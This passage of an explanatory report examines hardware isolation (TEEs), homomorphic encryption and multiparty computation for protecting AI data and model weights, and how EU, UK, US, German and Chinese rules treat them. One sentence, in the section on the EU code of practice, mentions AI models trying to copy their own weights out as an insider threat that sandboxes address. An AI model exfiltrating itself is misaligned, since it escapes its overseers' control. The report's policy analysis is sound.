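Some of ANSSI's objections would apply even if the chips were flawless. Customers choose a large cloud partly for its ready-made services, such as databases, identity management, monitoring and key storage. When one of these services handles a customer's data, the customer has to trust the provider's whole environment again and loses most of the benefit of isolation. Providers sometimes offer "confidential" versions of their services, but a customer has no meaningful way to attest software that the provider controls and shares among many users. Supplying its own encryption key does not help the customer either, because the provider's service still has to use the key. A customer can keep its keys with another company, but then an outage at either company, or on the link between them, stops the whole system.

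ANSSI therefore advises a customer who fears targeted attacks by its provider to switch to one it trusts, or to run its own hardware in a physically secure place. Isolation is still worthwhile there as an extra layer of protection. For highly sensitive data, the customer should also examine its hardware and software supply chain. ANSSI adds that isolation alone does not meet the rules on foreign law in SecNumCloud, its requirements for cloud providers.

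The paper also contains instructions for customers who expect active attacks from the host and need isolation anyway. They must attest everything in the trusted computing base, release secrets only after attestation succeeds, and install protections against the latest known attacks. Given the overall verdict, these are best read as minimum conditions that don't guarantee safety. To meet them, a customer has to build its own tools, which is error-prone, or buy opaque ones from a third party. It may also lose remote administration features if it removes the provider's software from its virtual machine. ANSSI recommends the technology only where the expected gain in security exceeds the development costs.

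Vendors cite ANSSI selectively. Ubuntu's article quotes ANSSI's description of the technology and acknowledges limitations, but omits its advice not to rely on isolation with an untrusted provider. That advice contradicts the article's middle position. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2026 framework mentions ANSSI's public stance as a sign of growing European attention, but also omits this advice.

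However, ANSSI assessed whether the technology is secure against a determined opponent, and the GDPR requires only security appropriate to the risk. If a hospital has a reliable provider and worries mainly about outside intruders and the occasional dishonest employee, it could accept ANSSI's whole assessment and still reasonably count isolation among its security measures. A defence ministry could not reasonably do the same, nor could a company whose provider might act for a competitor. ANSSI's alternative also has a weakness, because the customer has to judge a provider's honesty largely from contracts and audits, the kind of administrative control that isolation was supposed to supplement.

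### The cryptographers' case: no trust in the chip maker

Even an honest operator can't protect a customer from a dishonest or compromised chip maker, because anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could make a fake TEE look genuine. Cryptography avoids the problem if the server never holds a key that decrypts the data. As Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Cerium*, homomorphic encryption protects confidentiality mathematically and requires no trust in the server's hardware or software. An organisation that refuses to trust the chip maker therefore needs cryptography, because isolation always depends on that trust.

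Fully homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers. The client encrypts its data, sends it to the server, and keeps the only decryption key. If Enc and Dec stand for encryption and decryption, then

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊕ Enc(*b*)) ≈ *a* + *b*

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊗ Enc(*b*)) ≈ *a* × *b*

where ⊕ and ⊗ are operations that the server performs on ciphertexts without learning *a*, *b* or the result. The results are approximate in CKKS, the scheme that most researchers use for language models. The server returns an encrypted answer, which only the client can open.

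This restricts what the server can calculate. CKKS supports only addition, multiplication and rotation of a list of encrypted numbers, so engineers have to approximate every other function in the model using these operations. The server can also perform only a limited number of multiplications in a row on a ciphertext before it must refresh it, a slow operation called bootstrapping. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 bootstraps to process one prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

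Secure multiparty computation divides the data among several servers instead, so that no single server can read it. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, describe the usual version with two. The client splits each number *x* into two random-looking shares such that

*x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ (mod *Q*)

where "mod *Q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *Q*. With *Q* = 1,000, a blood glucose reading of 128 might become 731 and 397, which add up to 1,128. A second reading of 110 might become 650 and 460. Each server adds the shares it holds, giving 381 and 857, and these combine to 238, the correct sum. Neither server has seen either reading. Multiplications and more complex functions require the servers to exchange messages, and this communication is the main cost.

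The two servers can recover everything if they pool their shares, so the customer has to trust them not to collude. Huang and colleagues note that this is hard to guarantee when one provider runs both in the same place. The method protects against a chip maker only if the chip maker cannot read both servers. It replaces trust in one company with trust that two will not collude, whereas homomorphic encryption requires neither.

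These guarantees make computation slower. For homomorphic encryption, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a server takes to process a prompt, and *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the time for each token of the answer. For multiparty computation, *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) timed smaller models on two servers, and *From Models to Services* (2026) gives a figure from an earlier system, PUMA, for a larger model.

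| Method | Task | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One B200 | 241 seconds | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Same | Eight B200s | 43 seconds | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Same | One H100 | 366 seconds | Fan and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Same | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | You and colleagues |
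| Homomorphic encryption | Same | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds | You and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, each token of the answer | One A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes | Yu and colleagues |
| Multiparty computation | GPT-2, 128-token input | Two RTX PRO 6000s, one per server | 1.07 seconds | Ma and colleagues |
| Multiparty computation | Model with 7 billion parameters, each token of the answer | Three parties | About 5 minutes | *From Models to Services* |

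Jayashankar and colleagues report that one B200 processes the same prompt in 0.02 seconds without encryption, so their encrypted version takes about 12,000 times as long on the same GPU. Software from You and colleagues reduces the slowdown to roughly 3,000 times on an H100. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which running inside a TEE added less than 7% overhead.

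Generating an answer is slower still. At Yu and colleagues' best rate, a 200-token reply would take more than 17 hours. They used a single GPU from two generations before Blackwell. Newer or additional hardware would shorten that time, but not to the speed of a conversation. Jayashankar and colleagues stopped at the first token and left the rest to future work. All these models are also far smaller than the 397-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA tested under isolation.

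The 1.07 seconds that makes multiparty computation look much faster in the table leaves out most of the work. Each use of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, consumes 11.9 gigabytes of single-use keys, which someone has to generate and deliver beforehand, and the servers exchange 0.78 gigabytes during the calculation. Distance between the servers adds more delay. Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for BERT-base, another small language model, and project 9.94 seconds over a wide-area network, which is the more realistic case if independent companies run the two servers.

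Besides being slow, homomorphic encryption does not show that the server ran the right model or returned a correct result, and it does not hide the prompt's length or the client's choice of model from the server. A more serious problem for AI companies is that, in the systems of Jayashankar and Fan, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted. A developer that ran one of these systems on GPUs rented from a cloud provider would protect its users' prompts from the provider but expose the weights. Hardware isolation is designed to protect both the prompts and the weights.

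The delay is still acceptable for some uses. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest screening genetic data for disease risk, searching a client's documents before a trial, and checking bank transactions for money laundering, all of which can wait for tens of seconds. Computing time is also falling quickly. They report 155 seconds on four A100s, compared with an estimated 13,271 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware. At present, though, cryptography is a realistic substitute for isolation only where the model is small, the output is short and nobody is waiting for a reply.

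### Where the three cases diverge

The disagreement is partly about what the law requires. A measure that a determined provider could defeat may still satisfy a duty to provide security appropriate to the risk, but it would not satisfy a rule that the provider must be unable to access the data.

Whether isolation is enough also depends on who must be kept out. Isolation has the strongest support as a defence against other customers, intruders and individual employees of the operator. ANSSI's advice becomes relevant if the operator itself is the threat, and the case for cryptography becomes relevant if the chip maker is the threat.

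Whether isolation protects workloads from the operator is a factual question. The vendors and ANSSI differ on it mainly in how they interpret past attacks. The consortium treats side channels and other flaws as residual risks that a company can manage with patches and further controls. ANSSI infers from a decade of successful attacks that customers should expect more of them.

The consortium counts a signed attestation report as strong audit evidence, but ANSSI considers the report useful only if it covers all the software that could leak the data, including any the provider supplies.

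Finally, the three positions differ in which drawbacks they consider. NVIDIA counts lost throughput, which is small in its own tests. ANSSI is more concerned with the expert labour needed to set up isolation properly, which benchmarks don't measure. With homomorphic encryption, the main obstacle is computing time, which is currently prohibitive for a chatbot.

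## Security duties in law and whether isolation satisfies them

Few security laws name a technology. Most set a result, such as keeping data confidential, and leave each organisation to choose how to achieve it. Whether isolation satisfies a rule therefore depends on the wording, which usually takes one of these forms:

- The rule requires isolation or an equivalent measure.
- The rule requires an outcome that has to hold during processing, and isolation helps to reach it.
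- The rule does not mention data in use, and its detailed provisions concern other risks.

An EU regulation binds companies directly, but a technical standard may not bind anyone until a law or contract refers to it. Some of the most explicit wording about isolation is in voluntary documents.

### Germany's patient records: isolation as a requirement

Germany requires TEEs for its national electronic patient record, the ePA (elektronische Patientenakte). The requirement comes from gematik, which is majority-owned by the federal health ministry and writes the specifications for the country's digital health network. Section 311 of the fifth book of the German Social Code tasks gematik with building that network, according to its data protection white paper, *Whitepaper Datenschutz* (2025). The network's users include about 74 million people with statutory health insurance, 153,000 doctors and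 dentists in private practice, 17,288 pharmacies, 1,874 hospitals and 95 insurers. The insurers offer the record to their members through IT companies, which must follow gematik's specifications.

The servers have to work on readable records at some point, and normally the company that runs them could then read the records too. To prevent this, gematik requires a Vertrauenswürdige Ausführungsumgebung (VAU), which is simply German for trusted execution environment. Kurtze (2025), on gematik's developer blog, describes the VAU as a technical measure that lets the server process data in plain text while individual employees of the operator have no access to it. A doctor's request goes through these steps:

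1. The practice's software opens an ordinary encrypted web connection (TLS) to the record system.
2. It then sets up a second encrypted channel, which ends at a VAU behind the record system's web interface.
3. The VAU decrypts the request and processes the record.
4. The system encrypts any data that it stores outside the VAU, as the concept paper from gematik provides.

The ordinary web connection ends before it reaches the VAU, so without the second channel, an administrator of the servers in front of the VAU could read each incoming request. gematik added a chapter on this channel to its cryptography specification in January 2024, and the specification had reached version 2.41 by October 2025 (gematik, *Übergreifende Spezifikation*, 2025).

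Descriptions of the mandate differ on whom the VAU must keep out. Edgeless Systems' *Case study* calls the requirement "technical operator exclusion" and says the operator must verifiably have no access to the health data. The company sells confidential computing software for the patient record. Kurtze mentions only the operator's individual employees. ANSSI similarly distinguishes a rogue administrator from a hostile provider, and there is much stronger support for isolation as a protection against the administrator than against the provider.

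gematik has had outsiders examine the design. It commissioned a security analysis from a German research institute, published as Fraunhofer SIT's *Abschlussbericht zur Sicherheitsanalyse der elektronischen Patientenakte (ePA) für alle*. A second review came from TU Graz, a technical university in Austria. According to gematik's foreword, the Graz reviewers called the basic structure an "effective fortress" against serious threats such as a compromised operator, and the main safeguard is an architecture that distributes the cryptographic roots of trust. They also found four weaknesses in the specification, none of which leads to a practical attack without further preconditions. These are favourable findings about a design on paper, and they don't show that each operator has built it correctly.

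Isolation also does not stop an intruder with valid credentials, because a VAU would process the intruder's requests like any others. In December 2024, a few weeks before the record's launch, the security researchers Bianca Kastl and Martin Tschirsich showed at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg, that attackers could reach patients' records through flaws in how health cards and practice credentials were issued and checked.

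The German mandate is workable partly because gematik specifies the whole system around the TEE, including the protocol that clients use to reach it. A hospital that buys confidential virtual machines from a cloud provider has to design those parts itself. The mandate covers only the record system, so a hospital that exports documents to a language model elsewhere has to consult other rules.

### Banks and insurers: what DORA says about data in use

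The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9(2) requires them to maintain high standards of confidentiality and integrity for data "at rest, in use or in transit". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains the detailed technical standards.

Trade publications often shorten these standards to a duty to encrypt data in use. The actual text is more conditional. Article 6(2) requires each firm to have an encryption policy, based on a classification of its data and a risk assessment, with rules on "the encryption of data in use, where necessary". If such encryption is not possible, the firm must process the data in "a separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures to protect it. In practice, a firm has to work through these questions in order:

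1. Does the risk assessment show that this data needs encryption in use? If it does not, Article 6(2) requires nothing more for data in use.
2. If the data does need it, is encryption in use possible?
3. If it is not possible, can the firm process the data in a separated and protected environment, or which other measures would protect it equally well?

Recital 9 is more lenient than the article. It allows other security measures where encrypting data in use is "not feasible or is too complex", while the article uses the stricter word "possible". A firm that relied on complexity alone would have only the recital to support it, and recitals explain a regulation's purpose but do not bind on their own.

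The German Banking Industry Committee and German Insurance Association's *Position paper on the implementation of DORA's Encryption in Use requirement* (2025) contains both readings. It first describes a new requirement to encrypt data in use, which it attributes to Article 9(2) and the technical standards. It later acknowledges that the rules also permit protected environments and equivalent measures, and asks supervisors to count the industry's existing controls among them. EU supervisors see little ambiguity. In December 2025, someone trying to make a product DORA-compliant asked whether the act requires encryption in memory. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, rejected the question in its reply, *3476*, because Article 6(2)(b) already clearly specifies the matter.

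A TEE could qualify as encryption in use because its memory is encrypted. The processor still works on unencrypted values, however, and a strict reader would say that only homomorphic encryption keeps data encrypted throughout. On that reading, the TEE could still qualify as a separated and protected environment, which the standards accept where encryption is not possible. The choice of label therefore makes little difference, provided that the TEE is secure enough for the risk the firm has identified.

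The German associations doubt that banks need isolation in most cases. They argue that attacks on memory are unrealistic because the attacker must first get past several other defences. They describe confidential computing as a possible medium-term solution, but say that platform support is limited and practical experience is lacking. They also object that it moves trust from the cloud provider to the hardware manufacturer. They prefer access controls, separated systems and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store and use cryptographic keys.

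The argument about attackers is persuasive for a bank's own data centre but weaker for rented machines, because the operator can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory without breaking in. A hardware security module, one of the preferred alternatives, suits payment keys but cannot run a large language model.

The associations go further on generative AI and state that encryption in use is not yet technically feasible for large language models. If they mean homomorphic encryption, its slowness on such models supports this. But the statement is wrong for isolation, because NVIDIA's H100 already had a confidential mode when the paper appeared in July 2025. Isolation is now the most direct way to meet Article 6(2) for a bank that runs a sensitive AI workload in a shared cloud and whose own risk assessment identifies the operator as a threat.

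### Model weights: the EU code of practice and two US state laws

A model's weights need separate treatment because data protection law protects people, and weights usually matter to their owner as a trade secret. Governments also worry that people will steal the most capable models and misuse them. Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

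That article does not mention data in use, but the voluntary code that accompanies it does. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists objectives for protecting unreleased weights, each with a measure for reaching it:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- access controls on those devices, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged one
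- encryption in transport and storage as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not persist
- confidential computing "as appropriate", with hardware-based, attested TEEs, to prevent unauthorised access during use
- restricted physical access to data centres

This is the most direct reference to isolation in any of the EU's AI rules, but the measure applies only "as appropriate". The code also lets signatories replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if they justify the change in the report they send to the EU's AI Office for each model. Signatories must still protect weights during use, and isolation is the default way to do so.

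The duty lasts until the company makes the weights available for public download or securely deletes them, so an "unreleased" model can be one that millions of people use through a website. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model anyone can already download.

Signatories must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code defines the non-state outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Isolation is well suited to guarding against insiders among a developer's own data-centre staff.

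The code's definition of insiders includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out. A TEE gives little protection against this because the model runs inside it. The code addresses this separately through sandboxes, which restrict what the software inside them can reach.

The duties underlying the Code of Practice took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is optional, and a company can show compliance in other ways, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards the safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations elsewhere. If enough developers adopt isolation under the code, a company that does not will find it harder to argue that its own protection is adequate.

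California and New York regulate the security of model weights mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same model. Neither law mentions confidential computing or sets a minimum level of security, but isolation can still become binding if a developer commits to it in its published framework.

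### Rules that require an outcome

Most organisations that run AI on personal data are subject to broader rules that let them choose the technology. The most important, Article 32 of the GDPR, requires both the organisation responsible for the data and its contractors to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They have to consider the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people.

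Article 32's examples of measures to use "as appropriate" include the confidentiality and integrity of processing systems. The Confidential Computing Consortium's reading of the article therefore has a fair basis, but that doesn't mean the security must come from a TEE. A clinic with its own locked server and two trusted administrators could comply without one, whereas a company that sends genetic data to a foreign cloud would have much more to justify if it did the same.

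The UK kept Article 32 in its own version of the GDPR. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, including TEEs. The ICO says TEEs may help with security and data protection by design, but warns about side-channel attacks. It does not treat using a TEE as automatic compliance, and organisations still have to assess their own risks.

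The Prudential Regulation Authority gives UK banks and insurers more specific guidance. Its *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (SS2/21) sets out how it expects firms to comply with its outsourcing rules. The section on outsourced data, *Data security*, calls for "robust controls for data-in-transit, data-in-memory, and data-at-rest". The controls depend on how important and risky the arrangement is, and may include encryption and key management, access controls, and careful configuration, because misconfigured cloud services are a major cause of breaches. A firm can't meet this expectation by encrypting only its disks and network traffic. It may choose isolation to protect data in memory, but the regulator allows other controls.

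In the US, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all electronic health information they hold. Encryption is "addressable", which means that an organisation must use it if this is reasonable and appropriate, considering the organisation's size, the cost and the risk. Otherwise, it must document the reason and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. An organisation can easily include isolation in this assessment, although the rule does not mention data in use.

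The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. The proposal would remove the "addressable" category and require encryption of stored and transmitted health information, with limited exceptions. It is not binding unless the department adopts it as a final rule. Even then, the encryption requirement would not cover data in use.

HIPAA's breach rule is less helpful to users of isolation. An organisation must notify patients of a breach only if the information was "unsecured", so encryption by an approved method removes the duty. The department's 2009 guidance lists data in use as a state in which information may be vulnerable, but approves encryption methods only for data at rest and in transit. If an intruder copied ciphertext from a TEE's memory, a hospital therefore couldn't safely assume that this exemption applied. It could still avoid notifying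 patients if a risk assessment showed a low probability that the information had been compromised.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) is more explicit. Item PR.DS-10 lists protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data in use as a separate outcome. NIST's examples of how to achieve it are modest, such as clearing confidential data from memory once a program no longer needs it and keeping other users and processes on the same machine from accessing it. Isolation directly does the second. The framework is voluntary for private companies, although a contract or a sector regulator can require it.

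China has a national standard for confidential computing, GB/T 45230-2025. Regulators adopted it on 24 January 2025 and it took effect on 1 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *General framework for confidential computing*. The standard gives companies a common framework for building confidential computing systems but does not oblige them to use such systems. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes another standard in the same series as nonmandatory.

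The binding duty comes from Article 51 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which requires organisations to adopt security measures suited to the risks, such as encryption and de-identification. Following the national standard may help a company show that its measures were suitable. The industry alliance 全球计算联盟 has built on that standard in *机密计算平台技术要求与测评方法* (2025), which contains technical requirements and test methods for confidential computing platforms. Its drafters included Huawei, Arm's Chinese affiliate and the software centre of the bank ICBC, so large buyers and sellers may come to expect these features before any law requires them. China's separate security framework for AI computing platforms, GB/T 45958-2025, which is also a recommended standard, took effect on 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms*.

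### High-risk AI: a duty mainly about other attacks

The AI Act also has a cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas such as hiring and credit decisions (listed in Annex III) and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices (Annex I). *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but does not mention data in use.

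Most of the attacks it names reach a model through its ordinary inputs or its training data:

- Data poisoning means tampering with the training data. Isolation protects the data once it is inside the TEE, but it does not reveal that someone altered the data earlier.
- Model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained component. Attestation can show that the component is the expected one, though not that the expected one is harmless.
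- Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model err. They work equally well on an isolated model.
- Confidentiality attacks can extract training data by questioning the model. Isolation doesn't help if the answers themselves reveal it.

Isolation helps more with Article 15's general requirement that outsiders must not be able to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An intruder in the hypervisor who wanted to alter a credit-scoring model in memory would have to defeat the TEE first. This protection helps, but it addresses only a small part of what the article covers.

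The high-risk duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

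The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, already offered another way to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and the 2026 amendment added a matching provision to the AI Act. A high-risk system covered by both acts satisfies that part if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. Meeting them requires protecting the confidentiality of "stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data". The act gives encryption as an example for data at rest and in transit, and allows other technical means. Isolation is therefore more directly relevant to this route than to Article 15 itself.

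A related duty in Article 4a, also new in 2026, already applies. The article lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must use "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures", and other parties must not access the data. The article does not mention cost as a reason for weaker protection. A company that tests for bias on rented GPUs would have a good reason to turn isolation on, because it must restrict access to authorised people and show that it did.

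### The rules compared

| Rule | Wording | Group | What isolation contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gematik's patient-record specifications (Germany) | Processing in a VAU, without access for the operator's staff | Requires isolation | The required protection itself |
| DORA technical standards, Article 6(2) (EU) | Encryption in use "where necessary", otherwise a separated and protected environment or equivalent measures | Requires isolation or an equivalent, if the risk assessment calls for it | A direct way to comply |
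| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU, voluntary) | Confidential computing "as appropriate" for unreleased weights | Requires isolation or an equivalent, for signatories | The default measure during use |
| AI Act, Article 55(1) (EU) | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Requires an outcome | Protects weights from the operator's staff and intruders |
| GDPR, Article 32 (EU, with a UK version) | Security "appropriate to the risk" | Requires an outcome | One measure among several, stronger on rented machines |
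| SS2/21 (UK, supervisory expectation) | "Robust controls" for data in memory | Requires an outcome | A possible control for data in memory |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information | Requires an outcome | A measure that the risk assessment can include |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, PR.DS-10 (US, voluntary) | Protection of data in use | Requires an outcome | Separates data from other users and the operator |
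| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 51 (China) | Measures such as encryption and de-identification | Requires an outcome | A measure for which GB/T 45230-2025 offers a framework |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU, from December 2027) | Appropriate cybersecurity, with a list of AI-specific attacks | Does not mention data in use | Hinders tampering with a running model, but not malicious inputs |
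| HIPAA breach rule (US) | Notification if health information was "unsecured" | Does not mention data in use | May support a finding of low risk, with no clear exemption |
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Does not mention data in use | A practice that developers can commit to |

Meeting the requirements in one row does not guarantee compliance with the others. A German hospital that runs a diagnostic model in the cloud could use the same TEE as evidence under Article 32 and, from August 2028, under Article 15, but it would have to assess different threats for each. Good security does not by itself establish compliance with the French SecNumCloud requirements on foreign law or the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad.

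### How "appropriate" and "state of the art" change over time

The measures that satisfy Article 32 of the GDPR have changed since 2016, even though its wording is almost the same. Article 32 refers to the "state of the art", a phrase also used in Article 25. In its guidelines on Article 25, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains that organisations must take account of technology currently available on the market and keep reassessing it. They don't have to spend disproportionately if a cheaper measure works as well.

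Whether a regulator can expect isolation therefore depends first on whether it is available. Before the H100, no commercial GPU offered isolation, so a regulator could hardly have blamed a hospital for running a large model without it. Today a hospital can rent isolated GPUs from several providers, so one that does not should be able to explain why. ANSSI's advice to turn on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available strengthens that expectation, at least for ordinary CPU workloads. But ANSSI refuses to rely on them against a hostile provider, which limits what a hospital can claim after turning them on.

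If NVIDIA's range of 1% to 7.5% lost throughput is right for a given workload, a service that needs 100 GPUs without isolation would need roughly 101 to 108 with it. That cost would be hard to call disproportionate when the service handles records about cancer or mental illness. A small company that must also hire specialists to set up attestation has a better argument that the cost is disproportionate, because Article 32 refers to the cost of implementation and not just of hardware. Whether the cost is proportionate can also differ within one organisation, for example between a chatbot for patients and a tool that drafts training materials from public texts.

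The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the terms more strictly. "Best practice" is what providers of such models accept as the best approach at a given time, and "state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology beyond that. "Appropriate" measures are those suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether they come from best practice or the state of the art. An AI developer could therefore need to protect its weights more strongly than is common in the industry.

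These tests do not require perfect security. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a cyberattack on the Bulgarian tax agency that a breach does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. The organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and courts must examine the measures themselves. An organisation that decides against isolation should therefore record the threats it considered, the products and prices available at the time, and the protection it chose instead.

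A TEE that was once an appropriate measure may stop being one if researchers break it and the manufacturer cannot repair it, even though neither the law nor the customer's system has changed. Article 32 lists regular testing and evaluation among its measures, so a customer who turned isolation on in 2024 still has to check whether that chip and its firmware are good enough now.

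## Legal duties that isolation leaves untouched

Security is only one of the legal duties that apply to personal data, so a perfectly secure system can still be unlawful. Suppose an EU hospital fine-tunes (further trains) an open language model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 inpatient records. Doctors then describe new cases to the model and ask for likely diagnoses. Both the training and the doctors' queries run on rented GPUs inside a TEE. Even if no outsider ever reads the protected memory, the hospital could still break the law in several ways.

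### Permission to use the records

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis (Article 6). Using health data also requires a specific exception, such as explicit consent, medical care or certain kinds of research (Article 9). An organisation that collected data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one (Article 5). The hospital collected its records to treat the patients in them, so training an assistant to help other patients or to sell to other hospitals is a new purpose.

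Isolation cannot provide the missing permission, because computing on data inside a TEE still counts as processing it. Isolation can help a little, since Article 6(4) includes safeguards such as encryption among the factors in deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) adds that TEEs can enforce purpose limits by ensuring only the correct code runs on the data. That is useful once the hospital has settled on a lawful purpose, but a TEE would protect an unlawful training run just as well.

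The hospital needs a documented legal basis, a valid exception for health data, and a notice that tells patients about the training. Without these, it could be fined and lose the model. The European Data Protection Board noted in a December 2024 opinion that authorities can order an organisation to delete a model it developed unlawfully.

### Patient records in the model's answers

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it. If the assistant gives a doctor details about a patient the doctor has no reason to know about, the hospital has breached its duty of confidentiality. Isolation doesn't prevent this because the answer is supposed to leave the TEE. The ICO's *Trusted execution environments* distinguishes input privacy, which a TEE provides, from output privacy, which requires specific computations in the code inside the TEE.

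In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. In 10,000 of its responses, they found 3,192 pieces of protected health information that matched the original notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. They also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the source text and found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use, and 30 identifiers that automatic detection had missed.

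The Yale records still had their identifiers, and a hospital that removed them first would leak fewer. But the 30 missed items show that automatic removal is incomplete, and a rare treatment or a family tragedy can identify a patient even without a name.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned models on German discharge letters from a Munich hospital to write follow-up plans. Names appeared in the letters but not in the plans, so the task did not require the models to learn them. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted correct completions. Fine-tuning raised the count from 25 to 91 for a model with 1 billion parameters, but lowered it from 83 to 48 for one with 8 billion.

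Some of those completions must be guesses, since the models got names right even before they had seen the letters. An attacker would also need part of the original letter to use this method. The hospital therefore cannot predict from either study how much its own assistant will leak, and has to test the assistant itself.

Differential privacy is the remedy with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the software caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. If *D* and *D*′ are two sets of records that differ by one record, and *M* is the training procedure, then for any set *S* of possible models

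Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

where *δ* is a very small number. A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. Szep and colleagues used values from 2 to 8. At 2, a given result can be at most about 7 times as likely with a patient's record as without it, ignoring *δ*. At 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which is a weak promise. Actual leakage can be much lower than the limit, and on the discharge letters differential privacy cut one measure of it by more than 60%, the most of any method they tried. But training was unstable and results varied widely between runs. Further training that taught the finished model to withhold names gave more consistent results.

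Stopping training early to limit memorisation can make the model less accurate. In Li and colleagues' study, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

### Erasing one patient from a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain situations, such as when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. A hospital can often refuse to erase a medical file because other laws require it to keep the file, but that reason does not automatically cover a copy made to train a model. If a patient agreed to the training and then withdraws consent, the hospital can delete the copy, but the record's influence on the model's weights remains.

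Whether the weights still contain the patient's personal data depends on how easily someone could extract it. Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The hospital would struggle to show that its model meets this standard if it had leakage like that in the Yale study.

A TEE keeps outsiders away from the weights but does not remove a patient's data from them. The hospital could erase that data by destroying the key to the encrypted weights, but this would erase the rest of the assistant too.

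The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) describes retraining from scratch as often infeasible for large models. The hospital can retrain more easily than most developers because it can start from the open model and repeat only the fine-tuning, perhaps handling several requests at once.

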